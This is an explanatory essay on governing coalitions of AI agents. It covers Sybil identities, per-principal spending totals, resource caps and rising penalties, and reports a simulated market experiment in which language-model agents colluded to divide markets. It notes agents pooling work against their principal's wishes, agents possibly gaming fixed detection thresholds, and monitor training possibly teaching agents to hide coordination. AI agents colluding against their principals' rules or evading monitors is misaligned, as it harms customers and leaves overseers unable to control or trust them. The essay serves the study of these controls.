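| One organization | Log every step, tie each agent to a named owner, cap the number of agents and the resources they use | Testing whole systems, keeping agents' reasoning readable, getting firms to share failures |
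| Several organizations under shared rules | Require each organization to monitor its agents' messages and reasoning, watch the whole market for prices or bids that move together | Incompatible standards between suppliers, no shared place to test different organizations' agents together |
| Open environment | Treat other agents as untrusted, cap one's own agents' actions, tie agents to verified principals, look for clusters of false identities | No widely trusted issuer of agent identities, no reputation system that resists false ones, no way to halt a failure across platforms, nobody placed to watch all the agents |

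The framework introduces collusion only in the second setting, where it means coordination that serves the agents' own goals but breaks the shared rules. The agents in OpenAI's runs all had one principal and still pooled their work against its wishes, so the problem can arise in the first setting too.

When organizations agree to shared rules, Reid and colleagues want the agreement to require monitoring, because firms usually profit when their agents collude. In their example, several sellers' agents on a marketplace learn that the others match price cuts and follow price rises. Each seller must monitor its agent's reasoning, report any plan to coordinate prices and withdraw the agent. If this fails, the marketplace detects the matching price rises and automatically suspends the agents. But sellers also raise prices together when their wholesale costs go up, so automatic suspension could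 punish honest sellers.

In an open environment, most of the shared controls don't exist yet. A firm can restrict its own agents, but it can't make anyone else's agents carry an identity or accept a limit. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each problem but deliberately make no policy recommendations.

These controls do not specify where a limit on a coalition's total would apply. It could apply to each principal or to the resource that the agents use. Alternatively, public rules could prohibit and penalize certain conduct.

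### A total for each principal

The supplier in the $800 example can add up the firm's orders and ask for a signature before accepting the second one, but only if it knows that both trees belong to the firm.

*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) describes this knowledge as a function π, which assigns each identity i in a market to the principal who owns it. If s(i) is the amount that identity i has spent, the total for principal p is

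the sum of s(i) over every identity i with π(i) = p.

The identities are visible in the market, but π is not. The paper calls an identity a Sybil if its principal also controls another identity. By this definition, both of the firm's trees are Sybils, although neither manager meant to deceive anyone. If the trees order under unrelated names, the supplier sees one customer spending $450 and another spending $400, and accepts both orders.

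Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether the members of a network could prevent this without a central authority. A stranger can prove that two identities belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit that allows for only one. Douceur proved four results about such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ρ members. If the weakest member has one computer and the attacker has 50, the attacker can present 50 identities.
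- All identities must take the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can use one computer to pass it again and again under new names.
- If the network admits anyone for whom q existing members vouch, an attacker with q identities can admit as many more as it likes.
- The members who vouch must also run their tests at the same moment. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, even the weakest attacker can present 100 identities, by showing a different name to each group of ten.

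Douceur concluded that no large network could realistically meet these conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. This approach requires a central authority that gives each party exactly one identity. Some systems depend on such an authority implicitly. For example, a website that allows one account per internet address relies on whoever hands out the addresses.

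Networks without an authority can instead make extra identities expensive. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that Bitcoin and Ethereum replace one vote per person with one vote per unit of computing power or money, so an attacker can't gain votes just by inventing names. This approach would be less useful for the $800 rule, because a firm that could afford two deposits could still have two accounts.

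AI agents make false identities easier to create. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that copying an agent costs almost nothing and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct entities. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents. If those people ran all the agents, they had an average of about 88 each.

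Reputation scores are vulnerable too. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and recording their reputations on blockchains. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study that flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers on three blockchains as part of coordinated Sybil campaigns. Pushing an agent's score past the study's threshold for trust cost a median of at most 5.5 cents.

### What current schemes record about the principal

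Some payment schemes connect an agent to a person who already has an account. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some bank customers authorize an agent to buy things with their card. Reid and colleagues report that the merchant, its bank, and the bank that issued the card can all tell that an agent made the payment. The issuing bank knows the cardholder and could presumably add up what several agents spend with that card, but it would not see what the same person's agents spend with another bank's card. Visa and Stripe have launched similar services.

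Other schemes, such as Coinbase and Cloudflare's x402 protocol, let software pay without a card. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer argues that a payment layer alone can't distribute scarce goods fairly, because agents that can pay may buy all the tickets for an event. The engineer's organization offers a product for this problem, but the argument seems right, because a valid payment doesn't show how many other agents the same person is running.

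The cryptocurrency project World released a test version of AgentKit in March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that a person whom World has verified as a unique human can delegate that proof to an agent. According to the news site ForkLog, the agent can then show that it is backed by a real person without revealing who. A platform can use this to set one limit for each person, however many agents that person sends.

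Of these schemes, AgentKit comes closest to adding up activity across delegation trees, but it would not enforce the $800 rule. The two managers are different people, so a platform that counted humans would give each a separate allowance, although both spend the same firm's money. Each limit also applies only on the platform that sets it, so a person's agents could use up one allowance at one shop and another at the next. People could also lend or sell their proofs to someone who wanted a larger allowance.

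Proposals differ on whether agents need a principal. In *The Agent Economy* (2026), each agent creates its own identity when it starts and acts independently of any human sponsor. An operator could then create unlimited identities, with no record of who was behind them. The design in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) instead separates human principals from their agents, partly to stop "Sybil swarms" of copied agents.

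Even perfect identification of each agent's principal would not limit a coalition with several principals. If two unrelated firms spent $450 and $400, each firm's total would be correct and below the $800 limit, although together they would have spent $850. To count the orders together, the supplier would need evidence that the firms were acting together. Regulators similarly add up the positions of traders who have an agreement.

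### A cap at the resource

A resource's owner can limit its total use without knowing who is using it. Suppose a database becomes unreliable after 30 changes in an hour, and trees A and B are each allowed to make 20. If the database's gateway allows only 30 changes an hour in total and tree A makes its 20 first, tree B can make only 10.

Some of the harm falls on users who did nothing wrong. If a third tree requests five urgent changes later in the hour, the gateway refuses them all. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case in which several agents share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. Each agent has a reason to make as many calls as help its own task, so together they use up the allowance early, and even the agents that made few calls have to stop work.

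Asking agents to hold back probably won't prevent this. Reid and colleagues cite simulations by Piatti and co-authors in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. If one organization told its agents to take less, other organizations' agents could take more.

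The owner could charge for each change, which discourages waste but favors whoever can pay most. The owner could also slow everyone down as use approaches the limit. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the exact trigger for the slowdown secret so that agents can't plan around it, but this also prevents honest users from planning for it.

Reserving ten changes for each of the three trees would be fairer, but only if the owner can tell who is entitled to a share. Otherwise tree A's principal could start two more trees and claim three shares, as an advertiser with many domains could in the shared privacy budget. The owner needs identities only to divide access fairly, since it can keep the database safe without them.

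A resource cap also requires a total that the resource's owner can count and has reason to limit. The database's owner has such a total, but the supplier in the $800 example has no reason to stop selling after $800 a day. The firm's limit covers only its own orders, so the supplier would still have to work out which orders are the firm's. If the trees order from different suppliers, no single supplier sees the total. A cap would also miss the leak in which one tree reads a file and another sends it, because that leak takes only one file and one message.

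### Public rules with penalties

Elinor Ostrom's research, which Reid and colleagues also cite, found that people can sustain shared resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated violations. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system of rising penalties on language models.

In their simulated market, two firms make the same two products. Each round, both firms' agents choose how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The agents can't message each other, but they see the last 30 rounds of prices, quantities and profits. In an earlier experiment by Lin and co-authors, agents divided such a market between them, so that each firm made mostly one product.

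Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No rules.** The agents only tried to maximize profit.
- **Rules in the prompt.** Each agent's instructions prohibited collusion and dividing the market, but nothing happened if it disobeyed.
- **Enforced rules.** A program looked for signs of collusion in the public market data, and another applied penalties from a published list.

They call the published list a governance graph because it consists of the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm goes from active to warned, fined and finally suspended, and it can work its way back to active. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm whose market becomes less concentrated for two rounds earns a credit that reduces its penalty. The programs never changed the agents' decisions, but they sent both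 agents their current status every round and logged each penalty with its evidence.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now more than a year old. Each model played against itself and each of the others, which gave six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times in every condition, for 90 runs per condition. The collusion score ranges from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

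| Result | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a severe score | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with a strong or severe score | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Prompts alone did not reliably lower the average score, which fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents. With enforcement, the average score fell in all six pairings (p = 0.03, the lowest value possible with six pairings).

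Enforcement seems to have worked more by correcting the agents than by deterring them. The programs penalized or warned firms in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, almost five per run. They suspended firms only 12 times and rejected 244 other requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

### Did enforcement help customers?

The collusion score measures how much each firm specializes and how concentrated each product's market is. It doesn't measure prices. The difference matters because each firm can make one of the products more cheaply. With the costs and demand that Lin and co-authors reported, the formulas give these results:

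| Outcome | Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Each firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 47 and 27 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| The split that earns the most | 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 |
| The split that Lin and co-authors often saw | about 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 |

The last row would count as severe collusion because the firms specialize so heavily, even though customers would pay less than under competition and the firms would earn no more. So a lower collusion score doesn't necessarily mean that customers benefit. Profits in the new experiment fell by 16% with enforcement, which might reflect lower prices, but the fines also reduced profits.

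The enforcement program looked for high specialization and concentration, which also determine the score, so the experiment shows that agents will change a number when they lose money over it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. They also had no group of firms known to be competing honestly, so the results don't show how often the programs would fine such firms.

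### When a penalty is large enough

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which penalties should deter even an agent that cares only about profit. Write Δπ for the extra profit from collusion in a round, p for the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S for what the penalty costs. Collusion doesn't pay if

pS ≥ Δπ.

Suppose the supplier publishes a rule against splitting orders to avoid the firm's signature. Splitting saves the managers $20 worth of work, and the supplier catches one split in four, so the penalty must cost them at least $80 to deter it. If the penalty is a suspension and the tree can return under a new name for $5, the suspension costs only about $5 and won't deter them.

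Penalties therefore need stable identities too, or a deposit that the supplier can keep. The experiment avoided this problem because its two firms could not leave or return under new names. It also had one operator with authority over both firms, as a marketplace does but the open web does not. Unlike the other two kinds of limit, a penalty comes after the fact, so the first $850 would still go through.

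### The case for letting agents coordinate

The simulated market also shows a drawback of a broad rule. In Lin and co-authors' figures, each unit costs $10 less to make when the better-suited firm produces it. Under competition, each firm still makes about 27 units of the product that costs it more, and together they waste about $530 a round. Customers would be better off if each firm specialized and kept its total output high. The most profitable split is harmful because the firms hold back output, but a rule against specialization also discourages the savings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Idowu and co-authors, who list separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

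Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that agents need to divide up problems and delegate the parts to other agents and to people to achieve more ambitious goals. Some of this already happens across organizations. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns, but not customers' data. A fraud ring that moves between banks is itself a coalition that no single bank can see, so banning banks from sharing would help the criminals. Walmart uses agents built by Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, though the suppliers' negotiators are still human.

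Supporters of delegation also want checks on agents. Tomasev and Yadav (2026), in *How agents can delegate better*, recommend that agents divide work into parts that someone can verify and give each helper only the permissions it needs. They warn that agents tend to accept any request that doesn't break a firm rule, and say an agent should sometimes question a request or ask a person, which they call "cognitive friction". Both work for Google, which sells agents, but their advice would make some harmful coordination harder. For example, an agent in tree B might ask why tree A wanted it to send a file. However, none of these safeguards tracks the combined actions of two trees, and two orders of $450 and $400, one from each tree, would give neither agent a reason to ask.

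A marketplace that collected every seller's reasoning would hold the private plans of all the competitors, and a leak could help them collude. Reid and colleagues also warn that training agents to satisfy a monitor may teach them to hide their coordination. Their milder suggestion, limiting agents to fixed forms instead of free text, leaves fewer ways to collude but makes it harder to negotiate anything the forms don't cover.

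Often the principals could decide whether to allow the coordination. For example, when tree B's agents make database changes for tree A in exchange for money, the gateways could ask both principals to approve the trade, and a cap at the database could protect its owner whatever they decided. Asking for approval doesn't work when two sellers' agents keep prices high, because both owners would approve and the customers who pay those prices have no say.
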